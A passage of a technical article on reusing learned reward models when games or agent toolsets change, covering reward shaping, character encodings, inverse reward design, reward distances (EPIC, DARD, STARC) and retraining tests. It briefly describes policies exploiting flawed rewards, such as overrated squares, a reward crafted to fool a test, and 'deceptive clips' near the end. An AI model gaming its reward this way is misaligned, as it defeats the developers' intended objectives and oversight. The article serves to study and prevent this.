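| MiniGrid rooms (40 seed levels) | 12.19 | 9.00 | 9.21 |
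| Potions (20) | 3.78 | 1.71 | 2.38 |
| Maze (20) | 141.87 | 33.77 | 66.00 |
| Ranged attack (20) | 2.30 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

The agent in the first column had an advantage because it could practise on the full generator, which the copied policy could not do, but allowing such practice is the reason to keep a reward.

Removing the shaping term made the learned reward worse even on the seed levels. The researchers think the levels vary too much for a reward learned without the term to work well. In a maze, for example, the value of standing on a square depends on where the walls are, and without a shaping term that value ends up in the reward.

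The method's main weakness is that nobody knows in advance how many seed levels it needs. On MiniGrid, a reward learned from 30 levels trained a good policy on those levels but failed on the full generator. A studio therefore can't judge a reward by how well it works on the levels it was learned from. The new levels came from the same generator, with the same kinds of rooms, potions and enemies, so these results support reusing a reward on similar levels more than on levels with new settings and enemies.

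### Describing characters so that new ones fit

Adding a new character, such as a troll, to a game can stop a reward model from running at all. Developers often use a one-hot code to show a network which character is present. This is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the character's own position, so in a game with four characters the second is (0, 1, 0, 0). A fifth character needs a fifth position, and a network built for four numbers can't accept five. The code also doesn't reflect redesigns, so it stays the same if a patch turns a healer into a fighter.

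Pedrassoli Chitayat, Block and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Meta*, sort changes to a game by what they do to an existing model:

- After a breaking change, the model can't produce any result until someone changes its architecture.
- After an impactful change, the model still runs but performs substantially worse.
- After an unimpactful change, it performs about as well as before.

Impactful changes are more dangerous than breaking changes, which are easy to spot, because the model still outputs rewards and it takes some analysis to tell that they have got worse. For a reward model with one-hot codes, adding the troll is a breaking change and redesigning the healer is probably an impactful one.

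Pedrassoli Chitayat and colleagues instead describe each character by what it can do. They worked with Dota 2, an online game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. They collected the properties of every character's abilities from each patch's data and standardized them, because the files could record the same effect as a slowdown of 30 or a speed bonus of −30. A clustering algorithm then sorted the abilities into 68 groups, and each character was represented by a list of how many abilities it had in each group. With only three groups, a character with two abilities in the first group and one in the third would be (2, 0, 1). Each ability of a new character goes into the nearest existing group, so the new character's list has the same length as the others. If a patch changes an old ability enough, the ability moves to a different group and the character's list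 changes.

The descriptions were tested in a model that predicts how many kills each team will make, which is not a reward model. The data covered 61,254 professional matches from patches 7.27 to 7.33. Three networks trained on matches up to patch 7.31 were tested on patch 7.32, which added a new character, Muerta, and patch 7.33, which introduced a new type of character. The one-hot network needed a spare position for Muerta to run at all. The scores are areas under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

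| What the network knew besides match length | Unseen matches, 7.27–7.31 | Patch 7.32 | Patch 7.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One-hot character codes | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Counts of ability groups | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The last row is encouraging, since the network's performance did not drop over two patches that changed the cast of characters. The middle row is weaker evidence about one-hot codes than it seems, because that network was already at chance on familiar patches and had little room to get worse. The researchers' patch data also ran up to 7.33, so Muerta's abilities may have helped to form the groups. They warn that a large enough redesign of the game would require new groups, and that this would break their network too.

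A studio could describe a new troll to its reward model by its health, speed, damage and abilities instead of as "monster 14". The model can then accept the troll as input, and if the troll resembles an ogre from version 1.0, what the model learned about ogres may apply to it too. If the troll resembles nothing in the old game, the model still has no evidence about whether players want their companion to fight it or lead them around it.

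### Things the old data never priced

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She checks her reward on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which she never thought about, and drives through it.

Their answer is to treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wants, and to interpret it in light of where she tested it. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in the training environment:

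P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

Here w̃ is the weights Alice wrote, and w is a candidate for the weights she has in mind. The vector φ̃ records how much of each feature the robot meets, on average, when it follows w̃ on the training maps, and β measures how good a designer she is. Those maps have no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward she wrote. The lava weight in w is therefore multiplied by zero and drops out. Her choice of reward gives the robot no information about lava, so the robot should be as unsure about lava as it was before.

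The same reasoning applies to a learned reward. In fact, one of the paper's approximations turns Alice's reward into imaginary demonstrations on the training maps and runs inverse reinforcement learning on them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the candidates for the true reward need not be limited to the rewards the designer could choose. They can include a term for lava even if her own formula could not.

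Uncertainty helps only if the agent accounts for it when planning. Suppose each step scores −1 and the weight of a lava square is −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. The direct route takes 4 steps, two of them on lava, and a detour over dirt takes 8. The lava weights average zero, so the direct route scores −4 on average and the detour −8. An agent that maximises the average score therefore crosses the lava. If the lava weight is −10, the direct route scores −24 and the detour still scores −8, so an agent that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

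Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning of this kind on simulated maps with 5% lava. It kept the robot off the lava far more often than following the written reward did, even when the robot saw each square only as 50 raw measurements with no label for lava. In the hardest version, the measurements first went through a classifier trained to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target, which removed the evidence that the square was new. Sorting a troll's abilities into 68 existing groups carries the same risk, because a new kind of ability also ends up in one of the old groups.

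The researchers point out that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids a giant pot of gold. Similarly, a cautious companion would keep players away from a new healing fountain as well as from the trolls. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to solving this. Their method also needs a reward that is linear in known features and has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which restricted the experiments to small grids.

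Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, explain why a developer should keep several candidate rewards when moving to a new environment. If an agent will bake a cake in the same kitchen where an expert demonstrated it, two rewards that lead to the same baking are interchangeable. A different kitchen may offer options that the first one lacked, and the two rewards may rank those options differently. The candidates for a new kitchen therefore need to include the true reward, because a reward that led to the right behaviour in the old kitchen may not do so in the new one.

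The paper's experiments use two conflicting rewards. In a toy kitchen, flour can become pasta or dough, dough can become cake or toast, and no step can be undone. One reward values cake at 3, toast at 0 and pasta at 1, while the other swaps the values of cake and toast. Multitask inverse reward design (MIRD) keeps only rewards that produce a blend of the two originals' behaviour. These all lead to cake or toast, so the agent should make dough and then wait. A broader variant lets each food take its value from either original, so cake and toast could both be worth nothing. Pasta would then be the best choice, so the agent should leave the flour alone to keep that option open.

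The agent waits because it incurs a penalty for each action that would leave it less able to satisfy one of the candidates. It can start a plan and stop just before the irreversible step. In the ice cavern, a companion could lead the player to a frozen chest but would wait to smash the ice until playtesters had compared some clips.

MIRD lets the agent get more done, but the broader variant is more likely to include the true reward. MIRD also guarantees that following any reward it keeps is no worse than following the worse of the two originals, but this covers only behaviour in the environment where the developer combined the rewards. For a cavern with new options, the broader variant is the better choice, though it may take too much computation for a real game because generating each candidate requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning.

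### Adding, removing and changing actions

A new action is riskier than a new monster because the policy controls how often the action occurs. If the old reward model overrates a new grappling hook, training will produce a companion that fires it constantly.

The hook is a breaking change for a reward model that takes a one-hot code of the action as input. A spare position in the code would let the model run, but the hook's score would still not be meaningful. That position was zero in every training example, so training never adjusted the weights leading from it, and the score would depend on their initial values.

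Removing an action can make a learned reward misleading, even though the model has seen all the remaining actions. This happens when an action's score includes the value of what used to come next, as it may when the reward is learned from demonstrations. Suppose that in version 1.0 the companion could pick up a rope and then climb to a treasure room worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, having the rope was worth 9 and the chance to pick it up was worth 8.1. A reward that fits the expert's choices could assign 0 to picking up the rope and −8.1 to walking past. If a patch removes climbing, the rope becomes useless, but a policy trained on the old scores still picks it up every time.

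An action that keeps its name but gets a new effect causes the same failure as the swapped doors.

A state-only reward avoids all three problems. It has no action input to extend, and if an action's effect changes, the change shows up in the state the companion reaches. In the rope example, it would give 10 for the treasure room and nothing for the rope, so a newly trained policy would have no reason to pick the rope up. However, new actions can lead to new states. If the hook can leave the player dangling over the pit, the reward model has to score a situation that nobody has judged, and the methods for unfamiliar content apply again.

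For language agents, actions are calls to tools such as search engines, calendars and databases, which their providers change often. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that get a new name, tools that keep their name but behave differently, and tools that merge, split or have to run in a new order. In one test, a tool that multiplied by 0.5 was changed to multiply by 0.1. In another, random codes replaced the tool names, so only the documentation explained what each tool did. Agents that had been almost perfect with the original tools did worse after such changes, whether they had learned from examples or by reinforcement learning. The paper tested policies, but a reward model that has learned which tool name usually goes with which request could fail in the same way.

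A reward that checks the outcome doesn't depend on the names of the tools an agent uses. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a language model on tasks that involved 1,107 different tools, with about 62 available in a typical task. Depending on the task, the score came from a rubric, a programmed check or an expected "state hash", a short fingerprint of the environment's final state. If the request was to move a meeting to Tuesday, a check on the final state passes when the calendar is right, whichever tools the agent called. The check keeps working after a tool is replaced, as long as the new tool leaves the same record. But a state hash can also reject a result over a harmless extra entry, and someone has to know the correct final state in advance.

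### Scoring calls to unfamiliar tools

Many requests have no single correct final state, so developers also train reward models to judge the tool calls. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether these reward models can handle tools from outside their training data. Each test gives the reward model the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools, and two possible next steps, one correct and one wrong but plausible. In one test, the user wants some files copied, but the copy command works only on files in the current folder. The correct step is to change folders first, which the reward model can work out only from how the command operates.

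The researchers trained three judges from the same 4-billion-parameter model, using examples from two benchmarks. They then tested the judges on held-back examples from those benchmarks and on two benchmarks not used in training. The table gives the average percentage accuracy for each pair of benchmarks, where guessing would score 50.

| How the judge was trained | Familiar benchmarks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
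|---|---|---|
| No special training | 34 | 65 |
| On correct answers | 63 | 52 |
| On correct answers with written reasoning | 70 | 56 |
| By reinforcement learning, rewarded for picking the right step | 78 | 79 |

Training the judge on correct answers lowered its performance on unfamiliar tools by 20.4% relative to no training. Adding written reasoning reduced the drop to 13.6%. Reinforcement learning produced a gain of 21.8%, so the way a developer trains the judge may matter as much as the tools it has seen.

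Large general models did better still on the unfamiliar pair, with no special training. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 92% and GPT-5 85%. The comparison favours them somewhat, because both were on the three-model panel that helped decide which test cases to keep. Reward models made for mathematics or web browsing scored between 49% and 53% across all four benchmarks. When Li, Yao and colleagues used judges with accuracy below 50% to pick the best of eight attempts, the agent often did worse than with no judge.

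The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) concludes that handling unseen tools requires understanding their documentation instead of memorising patterns of calls. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach, building a reward model that reads the specifications of the available tools, the conversation and the proposed call, and returns a single score. They replaced the names of functions and parameters in its training data with random strings to stop the models that supplied the wrong answers from reciting memorised answers. This also gives the reward model less opportunity to rely on familiar names.

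On five benchmarks from outside its training data, the largest version picked the best of 32 attempts by a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. This raised accuracy from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.8% that a model over 50 times larger achieved with one attempt. Stronger models gained much less, and the method worked less well on conversations with several turns. For one 8-billion-parameter agent, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 72.5% on a set of single-turn tasks but fell from 67% to 61.6% on multi-turn tasks.

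*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar trouble with longer tasks. Training raised the judge's accuracy on a held-out benchmark from 57.6% to 71.9%, but only to 52.1% on the multi-turn part. The judge had to pick the better of two responses in both orders, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The researchers switched to comparisons because an earlier version, which scored each response separately, learned to imitate the spread of scores in the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

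A reward model trained on quite different tasks can also transfer to tool use. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained one on a web shop, a simulated household and a simulated science lab to predict, from the steps so far, how well a task would end. They then used it to pick the best of five attempts at tasks it had never seen. Scores rose from 76.1 to 82.1 on looking up information with tools, from 41.6 to 43.9 on changing to-do lists and spreadsheets, and from 52 to 80 on a text-based maze. They fell from 37.7 to 33.3 on planning puzzles. In a separate test, fine-tuning the agent on one task made it worse at the others, while fine-tuning the reward model on one task mostly helped with the rest.

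Most of these results come from choosing among finished attempts, which puts less pressure on a reward model than training does. Agarwal and colleagues came closest to testing a reward model in training. They took 16,000 examples that did not overlap with the reward model's own data and fine-tuned a language model on the 8,000 that the reward model scored highest. The language model averaged 62.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 61.0% after training on all 16,000 and 58.4% after training on a random 8,000.

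None of these experiments changed an agent's tools and then trained the agent by reinforcement learning against the old reward model. An overrated new tool would do the most damage in that case, and there is little direct evidence about it. A developer who adds a tool should therefore score the final state whenever someone can specify what it should be. Otherwise, the developer should at least give the reward model the new tool's documentation and have people check the model's scores for calls to that tool before training begins.

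## Testing an old reward model before using it again

The easiest test of an old reward model is to collect fresh comparisons from the new version and count how many it predicts correctly. Measuring its distance from a reference reward takes little computing, but someone has to supply the reference. Training a new policy on the old reward takes the most work but comes closest to how the studio will use it, and a reward model that passes the first two tests can still fail this one.

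### Accuracy on fresh comparisons

Suppose the dungeon companion's reward model agreed with playtesters on 75% of pairs in version 1.0. After the update, playtesters compare pairs of clips from version 2.0 and the studio counts again. Fifty comparisons would tell it little, because chance alone often moves a count that small by six percentage points. To notice a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁, the studio needs about

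n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

comparisons. The 1.645 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of the chosen size.

| Fall in accuracy to detect | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 75% to 73% | about 2,950 |
| 75% to 70% | about 480 |
| 75% to 65% | about 125 |

The studio should conclude that the model's accuracy has fallen if it gets fewer than 345 of the 480 comparisons right. The people who labelled Atari clips for Christiano and colleagues judged about 1,000 pairs an hour, so 480 would take about half an hour at that pace. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the test misses a real fall to 70% one time in five.

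The formula treats the old 75% as exact. If the studio has to estimate that figure too, it needs about 985 comparisons from each version. The formula also assumes independent answers, but 20 answers from one playtester are not independent. For example, if the model's successes on one person's pairs have a correlation of 0.05, the studio needs about 940 comparisons instead of 480.

Accuracy can also fall when nothing is wrong with the reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even perfect scores predict only 73% of choices when the two clips are 1 point apart, and 62% when they are half a point apart. If the update makes the companion's behaviour more uniform, the clips get closer in score and accuracy drops. To check for this, the studio can give some pairs to two playtesters. If people now agree less often than they did in version 1.0, the pairs have become harder to judge.

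Overall accuracy can hide a serious failure on one feature. Suppose trolls appear in 10% of pairs and the model's accuracy on those pairs falls from 75% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 points, which would take about 1,900 comparisons to detect. With troll clips alone, about 20 comparisons would be enough. The studio should therefore sample each new feature separately and pair clips from the same level.

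The test should also examine the reward model's highest-scoring clips separately, because training will push the policy towards them. McKinney and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and colleagues that a language reward model predicted people's preferences less well on pairs with high scores. The same labels give a first estimate of calibration error. But existing clips can't show how the model will score behaviour that only further training would produce.

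### Distance from a reference reward

Two rewards can assign very different numbers and still lead to the same behaviour, so a useful distance between them has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced such a distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which requires no policy training.

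EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping from each reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ inside the brackets stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E takes the average over them. If shaping raises the potential of state s, it lowers the score of every step that leaves s. Subtracting the average score of leaving s cancels this, and another term does the same for s′. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance either.

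When a language reward model scores whole responses, each response is a single step, so EPIC amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score and correlating the two models' remaining scores.

The two-door example shows why the dynamics matter. The true reward gives 10 for the treasure room G. The learned reward gives 0 for going left, −9 for going right and 0 for either room. The distances below give equal weight to four steps: going through each door, and ending the episode in each room.

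| Distance between the true and learned rewards | Original doors | Swapped doors |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| DARD | 0 | 1 |
| STARC, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

EPIC detects the difference between the two rewards even before the doors are swapped. Given a broad enough sample of steps, its distance is zero only if the two rewards lead to the same best behaviour under any dynamics. DARD and STARC compare rewards under one particular set of dynamics. The two rewards are interchangeable with the original doors but exact opposites with the swapped doors, so a studio using either measure needs to supply the dynamics of the new version. If it supplies the original dynamics, the distance will be zero even though the old reward will fail in the new version.

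EPIC gets its robustness by drawing S and S′ independently, but this means it also scores steps that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out that a learned reward's score for such a step is likely to be arbitrary, since nothing similar appears in its training data. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) instead draws the next states from a model of the dynamics, which keeps the steps close to those in the training data.

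In one test of EPIC and DARD, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Policies trained on a network that had learned to reproduce a shaped version of the true reward were as good as those trained on the shaped reward itself. EPIC put this network at a distance of 0.69 from the true reward, and DARD put it at 0.03. In another test, with a simulated robot arm, policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored 32.8, while those trained on a reward learned by regression scored 82.3. EPIC put the comparison-based reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression-based one (0.165 against 0.182), and DARD put it slightly further away (0.064 against 0.050). DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, but the small difference in distance didn't reflect how much worse the policies would be.

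Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works badly when neighbouring steps earn nearly the same reward, such as when a robot moves only a tiny distance per step. Noise in the learned reward then obscures the real differences.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances (the name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison) that cancel one more harmless difference. When going left leads to G 80% of the time and to E otherwise, a reward of 10 for arriving in G and 0 for E is equivalent to one of 0 and 40, because the average is the same. EPIC and DARD don't cancel this difference. One version of STARC does so by replacing each score with

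E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ follows the actual dynamics and V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The result shows how much better or worse an action is than that policy's average. A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives both an upper and a lower limit on the worst loss from using one reward in place of the other, relative to the range of the true reward.

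On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this version of STARC. In a continuous robot task, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples, and noise inflated the estimates. These were about 0.9 for two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.7 for two opposite ones. They still ranked the rewards correctly, so a studio could use them to choose between candidates, but they are too inflated to set a pass mark.

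All these measures depend on which steps the sample includes. Gleave and colleagues showed this in a maze whose wall they later moved. They measured reward distances only in the original maze, then trained new policies in both mazes. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random play | EPIC distance, random and expert play | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
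| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| State-only AIRL | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| State-action AIRL | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward in the original maze predicted good policies in both mazes. The researchers designed another reward, Mirage, to defeat the test. It matches the true reward everywhere except at one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random play rarely reaches that spot, so the measured distance was tiny until the researchers mixed in expert play, which got the agent around the wall often enough to find it. A sample of ordinary play could miss the companion's blocked doorway in the same way.

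Good coverage is hard to get in a real game. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) give the example of a grid with 100 squares. At least 10,000 steps from one square to another are conceivable, but a character that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. Their distance measure adds further averaging terms so that missing steps distort the result less. They also object that STARC needs value functions, which can take as much computing as the policy training these measures are meant to avoid.

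The larger obstacle is that measuring the old reward's distance from the true reward requires the true reward, and a studio that had it would not need a learned one. Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes. One is to use a proxy reward trained on a large set of human data. If the proxy is within 0.10 of the true reward and the old reward is within 0.05 of the proxy, the old reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. The other is to compare many reward models trained by different methods or on different data, and to trust the largest group that agrees. But reward models that all learned from version 1.0 can agree because they share blind spots.

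Distances are therefore most useful for choosing among several stored reward models once one good reference exists, or for checking whether two candidates are interchangeable. They are also quick to compute. A rough EPIC comparison of a set of simple hand-written rewards took 17 seconds.

### The retraining test

In the maze, the policies trained alongside the two AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. However, the large EPIC distances suggested a problem with the rewards, and training new policies from scratch on the finished rewards confirmed it. A developer who judges a reward model only by the policy trained alongside it can miss this kind of failure.

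McKinney and colleagues studied these failures in reward models learned from comparisons. Their main experiment used the simulated robot HalfCheetah, whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A program generated the preference labels from the true reward, with the random mistakes that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. They trained the original policy and the reward model in alternation, as Christiano and colleagues did, and ran 50 rounds.

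The researchers trained the original policy for different lengths of time, up to 8 million steps, but used 2,000 comparisons in every run. For each training length, they learned ten reward models, froze them, and trained five new policies on each, for a total of 50 retrainings. They then scored all the policies by the true reward.

As the budget grew, the original policy got better but the retrained policies got worse. The researchers explain this by the range of behaviour in the clips. With 1 million steps of practice, the compared clips ranged from poor running to good running. With 8 million, the policy improved so early that nearly all the clips showed good running. The reward model probably overfitted to them and learned little about how to get from bad running to good. A new policy starts by flailing, which this reward model can't score usefully.

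A reward model that comes with an excellent companion may therefore be a poor one for a studio to reuse. This is also a reason to keep clips of early, clumsy behaviour in the training data.

A second experiment showed that the design of the reward model also matters. Policies earned reward for staying in the inner room of a 20-by-20 grid, which a wall with a narrow gap divided into an inner and an outer room. When the reward model was a single network, some retrained policies did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, with some earning close to nothing. When the researchers averaged the scores of five networks, every retrained policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies performed about the same either way, so testing only those would not have revealed any benefit from averaging.

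The original policy spent most of its time in the inner room, so few comparisons covered the outer one. A single network sometimes scored squares in the outer room above every square in its training comparisons, and new policies went to those squares. Averaging the scores of several networks reduces such errors. Suppose a good square has a true reward of 10, unvisited squares have a true reward of 0, and each network's errors on unvisited squares are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. One network would then score about 2.3% of unvisited squares above the good one, or four or five squares in a room of 200. The average of five networks would have an error with a standard deviation of 2.2 and would almost never do so. Real networks trained on the same comparisons share some of their errors, so the benefit will usually be smaller.

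Both experiments used simple environments, simple true rewards and simulated labels. In a smaller grid world, longer practice did not make retraining fail, even though the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward grew after 400,000 steps. A growing distance therefore doesn't always mean worse policies. McKinney and colleagues warn that using an ensemble and less practice, which helped here, may not help in larger systems.

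Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran this test earlier, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 comparisons per run, then checked some of their reward models by freezing them and training new agents. According to McKinney and colleagues, failures appeared there too, in games far more complex than a grid world, but the check took up half a page and did not examine what made failure more or less likely. The developers of preference-based reward repair, a method for correcting an existing reward, have also run a retraining test.

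Retraining can also mislead. The training algorithm can cause a bad result even when the reward is sound, as Zhang and colleagues found when they changed the training algorithm used with AIRL. If the result is good, it holds only for the version tested. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. While A is reachable, the policy goes there and the reward passes. If a patch closes off A, the policy goes to C, the worst of the three. The studio therefore has to retrain in the new version, and a pass there is little evidence that the reward will work in the version after it.

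The final judgement also has to be independent of the reward model. In a game, playtesters can compare clips of the retrained companion with clips of the current one. If the retrained companion would lose 60% of comparisons, about 150 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that it is worse. The clips should come from several training runs, because McKinney and colleagues' single-network rewards sometimes produced both good and bad policies.

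### Why an accurate reward model can train a bad policy

For language models, a reward model's accuracy often doesn't predict the result of retraining, so checking accuracy can't reliably replace retraining. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

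The benchmark predicted performance well for best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one. The researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and following instructions. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results.

They then used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks, against 17 reward models. Reward models that suited the policy raised its score to around 60, even though their own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model, even a closely related one in the Llama family, or was trained on a different set of prompts. The base model mattered more than the prompts, and some of the reward models with the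 highest benchmark scores improved the policy little or not at all. Loosening the limit on how far the policy could move did not remove the gap.

When a developer moves to a new base model, the old reward model may keep its benchmark score but no longer train the policy well. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model and train a new one on their own base model and prompts, instead of reusing the finished model. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter policy, and all 17 reward models had to split text into tokens the same way as the policy, so the results don't show what happens with less closely related models.

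*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar split among generative reward models, which are language models that give their verdicts in words. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing the better of two short stories, while others only named the better one. Measured against the choices of a larger "gold" judge trained on Reddit votes, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But when the judges were used to train policies to write stories, the policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons.

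The same thing happened during the training of a single reasoning judge. Its accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 training steps to 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

The gold judge was itself an answer-only model from the same family, so it may have favoured policies trained with answer-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42, which is too close to half to confirm the lead. High scores also didn't guarantee variety, since in one setting 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy had the same opening line. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the study doesn't show that written reasoning caused the difference.

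*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why accuracy and training results diverge. Accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, but an error's effect on training depends heavily on the policy. An answer gains probability mainly when its score is above the policy's current average. Suppose the companion averages 1.5 on a level, and the reward model gives 0.5 to the clip that people prefer and 1.0 to the other. The order is wrong, but training would not move the policy towards either clip, because both score below its average. If the worse clip scored 2.0, training would move the policy towards it.

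Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a policy produces a mediocre answer worth 0.8 much more often than an excellent one worth 1, and the many other possible answers are bad and worth −1. Training on the true reward makes the mediocre answer even more common, and the policy can stay stuck on it for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 lets the policy learn the excellent one directly.

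Errors on answers that the policy almost never produces do little harm at first. But the theorem behind this claim requires the probability of producing those answers to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts. If the reward model overrates blocking a doorway that the companion rarely blocks, the error may therefore do no damage in a short training run but ruin a long one. The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt, and exact calculations instead of sampling.

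The researchers also trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the ground truth. The correlation between a reward model's ordinary accuracy and the language model's improvement was weak and sometimes negative. They proposed a harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a mistake if every worse answer scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. It requires samples from the current policy, so a developer has to recalculate it whenever the policy changes.

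### Accepting or rejecting a reward model at a version change

A studio can combine these tests into a short procedure. The numbers below are illustrative and assume an old accuracy of 75%. The studio should choose its own numbers before it sees any results.

1. Run the old reward model on clips from the new version. If it can't accept the new characters or actions as input, reject it as it stands.
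2. Collect about 480 comparisons of ordinary play in the new version, plus at least 20 for each important new feature. Reject the model if it gets fewer than 345 of the 480 right, unless playtesters also agree with each other less than before. If it fails only on one feature, repair it there before training.
3. If a trusted reference reward exists, measure the distance under the new dynamics, on a mixture of random, ordinary and expert play. Use the result to choose between candidates and to find steps on which they disagree.
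4. If the model will only pick among finished attempts by a familiar policy, accept it at this point. If it will train a policy, continue.
5. Freeze the model and train at least five new policies from scratch in the new version, for as long as the real training run will last. For a language model, start from the base model that the developer plans to use.
6. Have playtesters compare the results with the current policy. Accept the reward model if the new policies hold their own in every run.

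When a run fails in the last step, the reward model's score helps show why. If the score is high but playtesters dislike the behaviour, the reward model is wrong and the studio should reject it. If the score is also low, training failed to find behaviour that the model rates highly, and the studio should try another algorithm or a longer run before rejecting the model.

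## Noticing that a reward model no longer fits

Formal tests take place when a new version ships, but between releases the companion keeps training and players keep finding new ways to play. During those months the studio records thousands of clips a day and collects few or no fresh comparisons. The clips and their scores can still give several warning signs. Most of these signs measure change, though, and many changes don't make the reward model any worse.

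### Comparing new clips with old ones

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for one number at a time, such as the companion's distance from the player. For every distance, it computes the share of old clips and the share of new clips that fall below it, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 clips on each side, chance alone produces a gap above 0.061 less than 5% of the time. A studio that tests 50 features at once needs a higher threshold, about 0.087, to keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%.

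Testing features one by one misses changes in how they combine. Suppose players are hurt in half of the clips and the companion heals in half, both before and after the change. In the old clips the companion heals only when players are hurt, but in the new clips it heals only when they aren't. Each feature's distribution is the same as before, so the KS tests don't detect the difference.

Tests on all the features together can catch this. One of them, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the average similarity of clips within each set with the average similarity between the two sets. If clips resemble their own set more than the other, the sets differ. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) compares KS and MMD tests on images, with 10%, 50% or 100% of the new images altered. Alterations designed to fool a classifier were the hardest to detect when they affected only a few images. That is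 discouraging for reward models, because a policy that has just started exploiting its reward model also produces a few deceptive clips among many ordinary ones.

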